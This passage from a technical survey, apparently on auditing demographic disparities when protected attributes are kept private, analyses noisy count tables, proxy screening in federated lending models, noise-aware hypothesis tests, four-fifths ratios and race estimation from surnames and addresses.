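| Rates by group | Yes, with an error of 0.1 points, but only for the model in the table | Yes, for any model, because the auditor can match labels to new decisions. The error is 3 points | Poorly. It works for any model, but compression and noise add 6 points of error | Yes, for a model whose decisions the generator measured together with group |
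| Associations with other features | Only for features the holder built into the cells | Yes, for any feature the auditor can match to the labels | Weakly. The auditor can project any feature, with about twice the error of the labels | Only for features the generator measured together with group |
| Error rates | Only if the cells include true outcomes. The error is then 0.2 points | Yes, if the auditor knows the true outcomes. The error is 4 points | Poorly. The error is 8 or 9 points, because fewer people count | Yes, if the generator measured group, outcome and decision together |
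| Calibration | Only if the cells include score bands and true outcomes | Yes, but narrow score bands contain few people, so errors are large | Barely. Members of B outside a score band add error to the estimate for it | Only if the generator measured group, score and outcome together. *P2NIA* preserves decisions, not scores |
| Comparisons between individuals | No. It contains only totals | Not for a single pair, since 27% of labels are false. Averages over many pairs can be corrected | No. The error for one person is about 2, on a value that is either 0 or 1 | No. The records don't correspond to real applicants |

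The per-user projections of Kenthapadi and colleagues preserve comparisons between individuals because they compress each person's data separately. Li and Li found that such projections needed an ε of about 20 to work well for search and classification, which would let an attacker multiply the odds that a guess is right by up to 485 million. They got good results with ε below 0.5 only by weakening the guarantee to cover the one dataset at hand instead of every possible dataset.

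## Can a sketch show which other data stand in for the protected attribute?

A lender that finds a 5-point gap will want to know what caused it. If the model never used the protected attribute, the gap arose through other features, some of which may be proxies for that attribute. Finding the proxies requires comparing each feature with the protected attribute, which is harder when several institutions hold the features.

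Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, give the example of a bank with account histories, an employer with income records and a credit bureau with risk indicators, all about the same people. They train a lending model together without pooling their data, which is called vertical federated learning because each institution has different columns of one dataset. Each institution runs its columns through a small neural network and sends the output to a central server, which combines the outputs to make a prediction. The protected attribute is age, and only a trusted attribute holder knows it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2022) warned that models trained this way can inherit bias from their data and treat some groups unfairly.

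### Proxies and permitted features

The method of Wasif and colleagues, SCC-VFL, is meant to prevent a 25-year-old from getting a different decision than they would have got if they were older. Since age isn't an input to the model, nobody can test this by changing the applicant's age and running the model again. Someone first has to decide which other features would change with age, and which of those the lender may fairly use. SCC-VFL gives every feature one of three roles, which the paper illustrates as follows:

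| Role | Example | Treatment in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature, which age doesn't affect | Loan amount, loan duration | Stays the same |
| Permitted mediator, which age affects and the lender may use | Length of employment, credit history | Changes to a plausible value for someone of another age |
| Proxy, which age affects and the lender may not rely on | Housing status, number of dependants | Stays the same, while training tries to remove its information about age |

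Training penalises the model whenever its predictions for the real applicant and the altered version differ. The main measure of success is the flip rate, the percentage of people whose predicted outcome changes between the two versions.

Statistics can help find features that vary with age, but can't settle which ones a lender may use. Wasif and colleagues leave that to a review group that includes domain experts, a compliance lead or regulator where there is one, and at least one representative of the people affected. The group must give written reasons when it overrides the statistical ranking, and applicants can appeal against a feature's role.

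### Testing each feature against the sketch

The parties use a private sketch of age to produce that ranking. For example, the employer would test years of service like this:

1. It trains a model to predict years of service from its other columns.
2. It trains a second model of the same design that also has the sketch as an input.
3. It compares the two models' errors on people whom neither model saw in training. If the sketch reduces the error, it carries information about years of service that the other columns lack.
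4. It takes the errors of the model without the sketch and measures how strongly they depend on the sketch.

The last step uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which tests whether people who are similar in one respect tend to be similar in another. Let K_ij be the similarity between the prediction errors for persons i and j, and L_ij the similarity between their sketch values. After adjusting both tables so that every row and column averages zero, one computes

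HSIC = (1/n²) × the sum over all pairs i, j of K_ij × L_ij

The functions that measure similarity are called kernels. If similarity is the product of two people's values, HSIC equals the squared covariance. With a bell-shaped kernel, HSIC can also detect relationships that covariance misses. Suppose younger and older workers have the same average income, but older workers' incomes are more spread out. The covariance between income and age group is zero, but HSIC with this kernel is positive. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two quantities are independent.

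The paper's main description classifies features with a low HSIC as fixed features and those with a high HSIC as candidate mediators. The suspected proxies are the candidates for which the sketch changes the prediction error most. The rule ignores whether the error rises or falls, so it could also flag a feature because the sketch made its predictions worse.

In the experiments, the cut-offs are fixed fractions. The top 60% of features become candidates, and the top half of those become suspected proxies. With 20 features, the method would flag six as proxies even if none were related to age. The paper also mentions a correction for false discoveries, but a fixed fraction can't reflect how strong the evidence is.

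The German Credit results show why the review matters. Among ten features Wasif and colleagues list, the screen marked employment as a proxy and number of dependants as a fixed feature. In their worked example, which they call illustrative, employment is a permitted mediator and number of dependants is a proxy.

The screen can also miss proxies. If the employer has both years of service and years of pension contributions, and the two are nearly identical, each predicts the other so well that the sketch adds nothing, and both look unrelated to age. Testing one institution at a time can also miss a bank column and an employer column that reveal little about age separately but a lot together. Since neither score uses the lending decision, a flagged feature may not have contributed to the gap.

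### What the German Credit test found

Wasif and colleagues tested the screening step by removing it and treating every feature as a mediator. On German Credit, the average flip rate over 30 random seeds rose from 0.11% to 0.36%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.60 percentage points. The difference would be a little over two standard errors if the runs were independent, but they all draw on the same 1,000 or so people.

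The effect is also small. The test set has about 300 people, so the number of flips rose from about one every three runs to about one per run. Changing the share of features that the method treats as mediators moved the flip rate between 0 and 0.33%, with no clear trend. The model was right about 72% of the time, and predicting that everyone will repay is right 70% of the time on this dataset, so flips may be rare because the model gives nearly everyone the same answer.

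Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that the screen had found the right proxies, because without the screen the method alters every feature, and larger changes to an applicant are likely to cause more flips. A better test would compare the screen with a random choice of the same number of features and with a choice based on people's true ages, but the paper reports neither comparison.

A low flip rate doesn't imply a small demographic parity gap either, as Wasif and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran SCC-VFL on US census survey data for 60,000 Californians, with race as the protected attribute and income as the outcome. The flip rate fell from 0.79% to 0.20%, but the largest gap between racial groups fell only from 58.2 points to 57.7.

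### Two different sketches

The paper describes the sketch in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the sketch is an input to a model that predicts each person's features, so it must have a separate value for each person. In the privacy proof, it is a table that counts people by age group and by ranges of one feature. This table is the same for everyone, so using it as an input can't help a model tell people apart. The proof therefore doesn't cover the sketch that the four-step test needs.

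An appendix gives a version that does fit the proof, calculating an HSIC value and the difference between the groups' rates directly from the noisy table. But this version can't account for the employer's other columns, because the table contains only age group and one feature.

Building the table also requires bringing together each person's age and feature value. In the appendix, this is done by either the attribute holder or a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that its operator can't inspect. If the attribute holder does it, the bank has to hand over the column it is testing, even though under the set-up, institutions are supposed to share no raw data. An enclave or secure multiparty computation could avoid this, but the paper doesn't explain how either would build the table.

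### Noise scaled to the wrong quantity

The bigger problem is the amount of noise. If the table's length (the square root of the sum of its squared counts) exceeds a chosen bound S, the procedure first clips the table by scaling every count down by the same factor until the length equals S. It then adds Gaussian noise to each cell in the standard way, with S as the sensitivity.

Clipping limits the length of the whole table to S. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of about 4.8 × S, which is at least about 4.8 times the length of the entire table. Changing S doesn't improve this ratio because the noise grows with S, and adding people doesn't improve it because clipping shrinks a larger table back to the same length.

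For example, the lender's table of groups and decisions has counts of 4,000, 4,000, 900 and 1,100, so its length is about 5,833. With S = 100, the count of 900 shrinks to 15.4 and gets noise with a standard deviation of 484. In the original units, that standard deviation is about 28,000 people, in a dataset of 10,000.

This noise is unnecessary, because adding or removing one person changes one cell by one, a fact established in the paper's proof before the clipping step. Noise scaled to that effect would require no clipping and would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 people per cell, or 6.9 under the change-of-group standard. Clipping each person's contribution is useful when that contribution has no natural limit, as with the updates a record produces while a neural network trains. The procedure here instead clips everyone's total, then sets the noise as if one person could account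 for all of it.

The privacy guarantee for one table still holds, but the table is useless at ordinary values of ε. Reducing the error in the lender's table to 58 people per cell would require an ε of about 484, and the recipe isn't valid for ε above 1.

The paper doesn't state which ε the experiments used, and its tables of settings and sweeps over other parameters also omit δ, S and the noise level. The ε in its robustness tests and on the project page of Wasif and colleagues is a different quantity, which measures how far an attacker may alter a feature. The results suggest the noise was small. In the list of ten German Credit features, the roles exactly follow the order of how much each feature reveals about age, whereas noise at ε = 1 would have made the order almost random. If the noise was small, the German Credit results don't show that the screen works at a meaningful level of privacy.

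### Twenty features and repeated screening

The guarantee also covers only one feature at a time. German Credit has about 20 features, and 20 tables at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 20 under basic composition. SCC-VFL repeats the screening during training, and each repeat adds another 20, so one initial screen and four repeats would bring the total to 100. Wasif and colleagues say they limit the number of repeats, but they leave a full calculation of the combined privacy loss to future work.

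Treating all 20 tables as one release requires much less noise, because the Gaussian sensitivity is then √20, or about 4.5. For a total ε of 1, the noise in each cell would be about 22 people. Five rounds of screening would raise it to 48.

That is accurate enough for the lender. Suppose 30% of group A and 45% of group B rent their homes. Noise of 22 people per cell causes an error of 0.8 points in the 15-point difference, which is less than the sampling error of 1.2 points. In a dataset of 1,000 people, the size of German Credit, the same proportions would give an error from noise of 8 points, and only the strongest proxies would be detectable.

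Randomised labels would suit the split-data case better. The attribute holder could send the bank, the employer and the bureau the same randomised label for each person. Each would then have the per-person input that the main text describes, without having to share its raw features. They could reuse the labels to test more features or repeat the screening without adding to the total ε.

At ε = 1, randomisation reduces the expected difference in renting from 15 points to 4.8, with a standard error of about 1, so the institution that holds housing status would easily detect it. A 3-point difference between the groups would shrink to about 1 point, which the institution could easily miss. With a large sample, the HSIC of every feature falls to about 21% of its true value, so strong proxies still tend to rank above weak ones.

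### Scoring dependence when one party has all the columns

An institution that holds both the protected attribute and the other columns can release private scores of how strongly they depend on each other. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) propose three such scores in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*. They use the scores to measure how strongly an outcome in a dataset, such as income, depends on sex or race, sometimes after allowing for another column, such as hours worked. An institution could use the same scores to screen for proxies by replacing the outcome with a feature such as housing status.

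All three start from the shares we would see if the lender's decisions were independent of group. The share of applicants who are in B and accepted would then be 0.20 × 0.49 = 0.098. The actual share is 0.090, which is 0.008 lower. With two groups and two decisions, the other three combinations also differ from independence by 0.008.

- **Squared distance** adds up these differences, halves the total to get a distance, and then squares and doubles it. The lender's distance is 0.016, so its score is 0.0005. Vologdin and colleagues designed this score to stand in for mutual information, a standard measure of dependence that needs too much noise.
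- **Repair count** is the smallest number of records that one would have to add or remove to make the columns independent. The lender would need 200 more accepted members of B, which would bring B's acceptance rate to 1,100 out of 2,200.
- **Top contributions** adds up the differences for the k records that depart most from independence. The experiments use k = 500.

For the lender at ε = 1, they compare as follows:

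| Score | Sensitivity with n records | Lender's true score | Average error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | At most 16/n | 0.0005 | 0.0016 |
| Repair count | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| Top contributions | At most 3k/n, or 7k/n when allowing for another column | 0.032 | 0.15 |

The noise hides the lender's gap in two of the three scores, but a noisy count table with the same ε measures it to within about 0.1 points.

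Squared distance works poorly because squaring makes a small distance tiny, while the noise has to allow for the largest possible distance. The auditor can fix this by adding the noise first and then squaring the noisy distance as post-processing. Vologdin and colleagues prove that one record changes the unsquared distance by at most 3/n when there is no other column to allow for. For the lender, that means an average error of 0.0003 on a distance of 0.016.

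The definition of top contributions doesn't match the published results. Taken literally, it would give the lender a score of 500 × 0.008 = 4, but the paper gives a maximum of 2. On the Adult data, the squared-distance score for sex and income implies a difference of about 0.043 for each of the four combinations. Summing over 500 records would give about 22, but the reported score is 0.175, close to the 0.17 from counting each combination once. The table above also counts each combination once. Under this reading, an easy improvement is to set k = 4, since there are only four combinations. This gives the same score and reduces the average error from 0.15 to 0.0012.

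In tests on five datasets with ε from 0.1 to 10, repair count had the smallest relative error from noise and top contributions had the largest. Errors for all three algorithms fell fastest as ε rose towards 1. The tests compared each noisy score with the same algorithm's result without noise, so they don't measure any error in the algorithm itself.

For repair count, that error can be large. Finding the smallest repair is so slow that Vologdin and colleagues split the data into blocks of 100 records, repair each block separately and add up the results. A block of the lender's applicants would have about 20 members of B, so a single acceptance would change B's acceptance rate in that block by 5 points. By a rough calculation, chance differences within blocks would bring the total to about 400 repairs even if the lender had no gap. With its actual gap, the total would be about 430, compared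 with a true figure of 200. Vologdin and colleagues acknowledge that using blocks makes the estimate less accurate.

The scores also depend on the size of the groups. With two groups,

distance = 2 × A's share × B's share × gap

If B made up 2% of applicants instead of 20%, the same 5-point gap would get a squared-distance score about one sixty-seventh as large. This effect may help explain the Adult results, where sex scored 0.015 and race 0.002. In measurements with ε = 1, about 30% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, a gap of 19 points, while the largest gap between racial groups was 14 points. The gap for sex was about 1.4 times the largest racial gap, but its score was more than seven times as large. Anyone who ranks disparities by these scores could overlook a serious one that affects a small minority.

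To screen for proxies, an institution with all the lender's columns could give each of 20 features an ε of 0.05. The distance for renting would be 0.048 with an average error of 0.006, so renting would stand out clearly. The squared version would score 0.005 with an average error of 0.032.

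## How much does the noise change an audit's verdict?

An audit can miss a disparity that exists, report one that doesn't, or find a real one and misjudge its size. At worst, it can identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. With the lender's count table at ε = 1, the noise barely affects the risk of these errors. An auditor would detect the 5-point gap 98% of the time with either exact or noisy counts, using the usual test, which raises a false alarm in 5% of audits where there is no gap. At smaller ε, or in smaller groups, the noise can change the verdict.

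### What happens if the auditor ignores the noise

The usual test divides the measured gap by its standard error and reports a disparity if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The textbook standard error covers only sampling error, so for the lender it is 1.25 points at every ε. The real error grows as ε shrinks:

| ε | Real standard error, in points | False alarms if the auditor ignores the noise | Chance of detecting the 5-point gap if the auditor allows for the noise | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time, in points |
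|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 1.25 | 5% | 98% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 5% | 98% | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 7% | 96% | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 13% | 87% | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.42 | About 30% | 54% | 6.8 |

The last column is 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as a disparity, and the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the estimate to reach that threshold 80% of the time. An audit using randomised labels at ε = 1 would detect the lender's gap only about a third of the time.

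An auditor who ignores the noise reports disparities too readily, whether or not they exist. At ε = 0.05, this auditor would flag the lender's real gap 85% of the time instead of 54%, but would also wrongly flag nearly a third of lenders that have no gap.

The right interval also depends on whether the auditor is asking about these 10,000 applicants or about how the lender treats applicants in general. The noisy table in the earlier example gave a gap of 5.13 points. For these applicants, there is no sampling error because the table covers all of them, and the noise alone puts the true gap within about 0.2 points of that figure. A conclusion about applicants in general needs the wider interval, from 2.7 to 7.6 points. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2020) warns that people use "confidence interval" in two ways when data are private, which causes confusion.

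### Two ways to allow for it

The simpler repair adds the variance of the noise to the variance from sampling. Kao and Reiter (2025), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*, give the 95% interval for a single noisy rate p in a group whose size n is public:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + 2/(n²ε²)]

For the lender's table, where the group sizes are private too, each group's variance is

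p(1 − p)/N + (8/ε²) × [(1 − p)² + p²]/N²

The auditor adds the two groups' variances and takes the square root to get the standard error of the gap.

This repair gets the size of the error right but assumes that errors follow a normal curve. Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than a normal curve with the same variance. Awan and Vadhan (2021), in *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests*, measured the consequences for two groups of 30 people at ε = 0.1. A private test based on the normal curve had an acceptable false-alarm rate when the target was 5%, but its rate was about 1.6% when the target was 1%. The problem is therefore worse for an auditor who uses a strict threshold, perhaps because the finding could end up in court.

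The second repair is to simulate the whole process, including the noise. For the lender, the auditor would:

1. Estimate the group sizes and the overall acceptance rate from the noisy table.
2. Invent a lender with no gap, by drawing acceptances in both groups at that overall rate.
3. Add fresh Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each of the four counts.
4. Calculate the gap from the noisy counts.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the simulated gap is at least as large as the published one.

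If that happens in fewer than 5% of the simulations, the auditor reports a disparity.

Awan and Vadhan's test follows this logic but calculates the distribution of simulated gaps directly, which is faster and avoids simulation error. They tried it at 19 acceptance rates from 5% to 95%, and its false-alarm rate was indistinguishable from the target at all of them. The ordinary test on exact counts did worse, because the normal curve fits small samples badly when acceptance rates are very high or very low. In their simulations, the new test also detected more real differences than any unbiased test could with 71% of its privacy budget, so a better test could add little. They assume that the group sizes are public and the outcomes private. The lender's situation is the reverse, so its auditor would have to adapt the calculation, as in the steps above.

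Simulation can also produce intervals. Kao and Reiter take 1,000 candidate values for the true rate, simulate 5,000 noisy results for each, and keep the candidates that could plausibly have produced the published figure. They prefer a Bayesian version, which weights every possible true rate by how likely it was to produce the published rate. Unlike the first repair, this version can't produce an interval that runs below 0% or above 100%. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) gives methods for surveys that sample each part of the population separately, which an auditor might do to include enough members of a minority.

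When groups have thousands of people and ε = 1, the two repairs give nearly the same answer. Simulation is worth the extra work when a cell has only a few dozen people or the threshold is strict.

### How large a group has to be

The variance formula also gives the group size below which noise outweighs sampling error:

N = (8/ε²) × [(1 − p)² + p²]/[p(1 − p)]

With an acceptance rate near 50%, as at the lender, the threshold is 16/ε² people, which is 16 at ε = 1, 64 at ε = 0.5 and 1,600 at ε = 0.1. For a group at the threshold, the standard error is 41% larger than it would be with exact counts. Keeping the increase below 5% requires a group about ten times as large.

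The threshold is higher for decisions that are rare or nearly universal. For example, it is 73/ε² if a lender accepts 10% of a group. It falls to 4/ε² for group B if the auditor already knows everyone's decision and the holder publishes only the two counts for that group.

These are the smallest gaps an auditor would detect 80% of the time between a group of the given size and a much larger one, in percentage points:

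| People in the group | Exact counts | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 35 | 50 | None |
| 100 | 14 | 15 | 58 |
| 400 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 16 |
| 1,600 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (Shoham and Ligett, 2026) again finds that privacy noise matters mostly where there was already too little data. The table supports this at ε = 1, since even exact counts reveal little about a group of 16 people. It doesn't support it at ε = 0.1, where exact counts for 400 people would reveal a gap of 7 points but noisy counts would miss most gaps below 16 points.

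A holder can unintentionally end up at ε = 0.1 by splitting a budget of ε = 1 equally among ten tables. This raises the threshold from 16 people to 1,600, because the threshold depends on the square of ε. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models the choice of how to split the budget, which determines how well the audit can detect harm in each statistic. An equal split may leave every statistic too noisy to show a problem in a small group.

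Intersectional groups, such as women of one race in one age band, get small quickly as attributes are combined. Five racial categories, two sexes and six age bands make 60 groups, so the lender's 10,000 applicants would average 167 per group. The smallest detectable gap in a group of that size is about 11 points at ε = 1, almost the same as with exact counts, and about 35 points at ε = 0.1.

Testing 60 groups also makes false alarms likely. If the tests are independent and each uses the usual 5% threshold, an audit of a lender with no disparities has a 95% chance of at least one. The standard correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the smallest detectable gap at ε = 1 to about 17 points. The corrected threshold also lies in the extreme tail, where the normal curve fits Laplace noise worst, so the auditor should simulate the noise rather than rely on the normal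 approximation. *Access Denied* adds that people in narrow intersectional groups may need privacy most, which is a reason not to simply give those groups a larger ε.

### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

US employment auditors often use the 80% rule (or four-fifths rule), which divides each group's selection rate by the highest one. The lender's ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 0.95 at ε = 1. The lender passes comfortably even though its gap is clearly not zero, so the choice of measure changes the verdict far more than the noise does.

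Ratios are less stable when the group with the highest rate is small, because its noisy rate is the denominator. Equal errors in either direction don't cancel out, since dividing by 15 instead of a true count of 20 makes the result a third too high, while dividing by 25 makes it only a fifth too low. The average ratio is therefore too high, which makes disparities look smaller. For a group of 40 people with 20 accepted, sampling error raises the average ratio by about 2.5%, and noise at ε = 1 adds about 1%. In Shoham and Ligett's simulations, too, sampling causes more of the bias than moderate Laplace noise.

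For a single audit, the spread is a bigger problem than the bias. Suppose the large group's acceptance rate is 35% and the small group's is 50%. The true ratio is 0.70, which fails the rule. An auditor with exact counts would still see a ratio above 0.8 about 21% of the time, and an auditor with noisy counts would see one about 25% of the time.

The rule can also show a disparity where none exists. If a large group and ten groups of 40 all have a true acceptance rate of 50%, the highest measured rate among the ten small groups would typically be about 62% by chance with exact counts, and 64% with noise at ε = 1. The large group's ratio to that rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.78, so the noise would turn a borderline result into a failure. Comparing every group with one large reference group, chosen in advance, avoids this.

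Shoham and Ligett also tested ratios on data from real medical trials. In an aspirin trial, 189 of 11,034 people on placebo and 104 of 11,037 on aspirin had heart attacks. At ε = 0.5, the interval for the ratio of the two rates widened only from 0.26 to 0.30. In a tuberculosis trial with 107 patients, the average width rose from 0.46 to 141. A typical interval would be about 1.1 wide, and nearly all of the excess comes from a handful of the 100,000 simulated releases, in which the noise pushed a count of 38 down to the permitted minimum of 1. An auditor who gets one of these extremely wide intervals should treat the release as failed and not report the ratio. The widths for both trials match noise of scale 2/ε, twice what the paper states, so under the stated method they correspond to ε = 0.25.

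### Noisy tables compared with individual records

Even a perfect method for noisy tables would be a poor choice if auditors could learn more from other kinds of protected data. *Access Denied*, by Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, compares the options in two case studies. The first uses data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia. A model predicts whether a parolee will reoffend within three years, and the auditor looks for a demographic parity gap between Black and White people. The second uses data on 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. A model predicts whether a person has public health insurance, and the auditor averages two differences between racial groups, in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

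Each simulation trained the model on 70% of the records and kept the other 30% for the audit, repeating this over 100 random splits. Both models had fairly small disparities, so Zaccour and colleagues also made versions with large ones by assigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group. They gave the auditor three levels of access:

- **Totals only:** tables of predictions against true outcomes for each group, with or without noise.
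- **Records with predictions:** individual data, along with the model's predictions or the ability to query the model.
- **Records without predictions:** individual data and a description of the model, from which the auditor has to train a copy.

The main measure was the share of estimates that fell inside the 95% interval from the full audit data. These are the results for the reoffending model with a large disparity, where the full audit set has 7,750 people:

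| What the auditor receives | Estimates inside the full-data interval |
|---|---|
| Noisy table, 7,750 people, ε = 0.5 | 100% |
| Noisy table, 7,750 people, ε = 0.05 | 63% |
| Noisy table, 5,000 people, ε = 0.5 | 97% |
| Noisy table, 1,000 people, ε = 1 | 52% |
| Noisy table, 1,000 people, ε = 0.5 | 41% |
| Real records for a 20% sample, about 1,550 people | 50% |
| Real records, with 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | Under 1% |
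| Synthetic records | Under 1% |

The low scores for tables of 1,000 people are due mostly to the small sample rather than differential privacy. The real records for 1,550 people did no better than the noisy table at ε = 1.

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that an auditor is unlikely to reach the wrong verdict from a noisy table of 1,000 people with ε as low as about 0.5, or from one of more than 5,000 people with ε as low as about 0.05. The estimated size of the disparity may still be somewhat off. If privacy is measured against a change in one person's group, these values become ε = 1 and ε = 0.1, which give thresholds of 16 and 1,600 people in each group.

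The first recommendation is sound, since 1,000 people from the reoffending data would include about 425 White people, the smaller group. The second is optimistic. The smaller group makes up about 20% of the insurance data, so a sample of 5,000 would include only about 1,000 people from it, and noise would be the larger source of error. With a large disparity, only 10% of the estimates from that sample fell inside the full-data interval at ε = 0.05, compared with 44% at ε = 0.5. The published scores for small disparities are harder to use because they are identical for 1,000 and 5,000 people in both case studies, which suggests a copying error.

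Individual records without noise gave accurate results when the sample was large and complete. But anonymisation often means sharing fewer people's records or fewer columns, and either can make the results misleading. In samples of 1,000 people with a true gap of 7 points, more than 10% of the estimates identified the wrong group as disadvantaged, and in samples of 500 a quarter did. A textbook calculation for 1,000 people gives about 1%. Part of the difference is probably because the study resampled each sample, which adds a second round of sampling error. Removing columns matters when the auditor has to run the model on the reduced records. The reoffending results became unreliable after five to seven of the least important columns were removed, and the insurance results after two or three. An outside auditor may not know that a column is missing.

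Training a copy of the model worked as well as having the original model's predictions, as long as the auditor had just as many records left for the audit after training. For the reoffending model, this required about 160% more records.

Synthetic records did worst. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, and whenever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. In the records from PrivBayes, the only one of the four designed for differential privacy, the groups always appeared to fare equally, regardless of the real disparity. The other three understated disparities even without privacy noise, so the problem lies in what the generators learn. *P2NIA* got much better results by having its generators preserve the relationships among group, outcome and decision. A platform that supplies synthetic data without preserving those relationships could appear to cooperate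 while hiding the disparity from the auditor.

### Auditing a platform's relevance scores

Sometimes the auditor knows people's groups and the platform has to hide something else. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, bought job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn to see who was shown them. They paired advertisements for jobs that have similar requirements but different proportions of men and women in the existing workforce, such as delivering pizzas for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Facebook's delivery differed by sex in a way qualifications couldn't explain, and they found no such effect on LinkedIn. But an outsider can only infer the algorithm's behaviour from who sees the advertisements, which also depends on rival bids and on who is online.

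*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes that platforms support such audits directly. The auditor recruits volunteers whose groups and qualifications it knows, then uploads a list of them with a test advertisement. The platform calculates a relevance score that predicts how likely each person is to engage with the advertisement. Since the score could reveal someone's past activity, the platform returns only a count of people at each score, with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. The auditor then compares the noisy counts for qualified people in each group, as in an equal opportunity gap.

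For A groups, Y possible scores, a tolerated gap of α and a failure probability of δ, they prove that the smallest group needs at least this many qualified people:

- **Without privacy:** (2/α²) × ln(2AY/δ)
- **With privacy:** (8/α²) × ln(3AY/δ), if ε is above α/2

In the paper's example, with two groups, 100 possible scores, a tolerated gap of 20 points and 95% confidence, the noise raises the number of people required in each group from 450 to 1,879, a factor of 4.17. According to the paper, the factor is about 4 for typical audits and never above 6.34.

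The factor of 4 comes mainly from the proof, which reserves half the permitted error for noise and half for sampling. Halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the required sample. In the example, noise requires that half when ε is near 0.1, the smallest value the theorem allows there. At ε = 1 it requires far less, and reserving 15% of the permitted error for noise lowers the required sample to about 650 people. The proposal is therefore more practical than its headline figure suggests, at least for one test, but each new advertisement tested on the same volunteers uses more of the privacy budget.

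The tolerated gap is large, though. Like *P2NIA*, Imana and colleagues liken the four-fifths rule to a gap of 20 points, which is twice the gap the rule allows at the lender. By their formula, halving α roughly quadruples the sample again, to about 7,500 people in each group.

### What the auditor should publish

Readers need to know how much noise went into an audit to check its verdict. The auditor should first report ε, any δ, and whether the guarantee covers a change to a person's group or to their whole record. If the same people appear in other releases, the auditor should also report the total privacy loss across all of them.

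An auditor also needs to know the mechanism, meaning the noise distribution, its scale and the quantities it applies to. Without the scale, which Meta has not disclosed for its advertising audits, an outsider can neither correct the standard error nor simulate the noise. In 2021, Imana and colleagues asked platforms to replace improvised privacy techniques with ones whose statistical effects auditors can analyse. Kao and Reiter also favour publishing the noisy values unclipped, as the US Census Bureau did with noisy counts from the 2020 census.

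The auditor should state whether the interval covers only the people in the data or also future applicants. The auditor can also report the share of the variance that comes from noise, which Shoham and Ligett suggest calculating from the published table. For the lender's gap, that share is under 1% at ε = 1 and about 41% at ε = 0.1. If the share is high, the holder can improve the audit by using a larger ε, but if it is low, only data on more people would help.

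Finally, the auditor should state the smallest gap the audit could have reliably detected. Otherwise, a finding of "no significant disparity" could mean either that the lender treats both groups alike or that there was too much noise to tell. For the lender, an adequate statement would be: "The demographic parity gap is 5.1 points, with a 95% interval for applicants in general of 2.7 to 7.6. The four counts contain unclipped Laplace noise of scale 2, which gives ε = 1 for a change in one person's group. The audit had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.5 points."

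## How have companies measured disparities with noisy demographic data?

In the lending example, the attribute holder knows everyone's true group. Technology companies usually don't know their users' race, so most estimate it and then protect the estimates. Meta and LinkedIn estimate race from names and addresses, while Airbnb has people judge it from names and photos. Apple instead asks users to share details from their identity cards. Errors in estimated race can be larger than the privacy noise and harder to correct.

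### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines two US census tables. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each postcode area. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, give the formula that LinkedIn uses:

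Pr(group | surname, area) = Pr(group | surname) × Pr(area | group) ÷ the sum of this product over all groups

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are in group B, and the applicant's area is home to 1% of everyone in B and 0.25% of everyone in A. The chance that the applicant is in B is then

(0.6 × 0.01)/(0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.0025) ≈ 86%

A person's address can outweigh their surname in an estimate of their ethnicity. In a mock example from LinkedIn's team, someone named Johnson in a Puerto Rican postcode has an 89% chance of being Hispanic.

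The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which is often false. For example, Asian Americans called Kim may be more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Koreatown in Los Angeles. BISG is also less accurate for younger people, and LinkedIn's version relies on 2010 census tables with no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent. Osoba and colleagues compared BISG with members' own answers. They found that adding first names made no meaningful difference, but leaving out addresses made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

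Randomised labels are often wrong too, but the holder chooses their error rate and can publish it. Their errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, whereas BISG's errors depend on names and addresses, which may also affect those decisions.

Suppose BISG gives 2,000 of the lender's applicants a 70% chance of being in B and the other 8,000 a 7.5% chance. Assume that these probabilities are exactly right, so that B has 2,000 members as before. An auditor can weight each applicant by probability, as LinkedIn does, or assign each one to the likelier group, which is roughly what Meta does. How well either method works depends on why acceptance rates differ (gaps in percentage points):

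| How the lender decides | True gap | Gap from weighting | Gap from assigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 50% of A and 45% of B, whatever their name and address | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Accepts 45% of the 2,000 and 50% of the 8,000, whatever their group | 3.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

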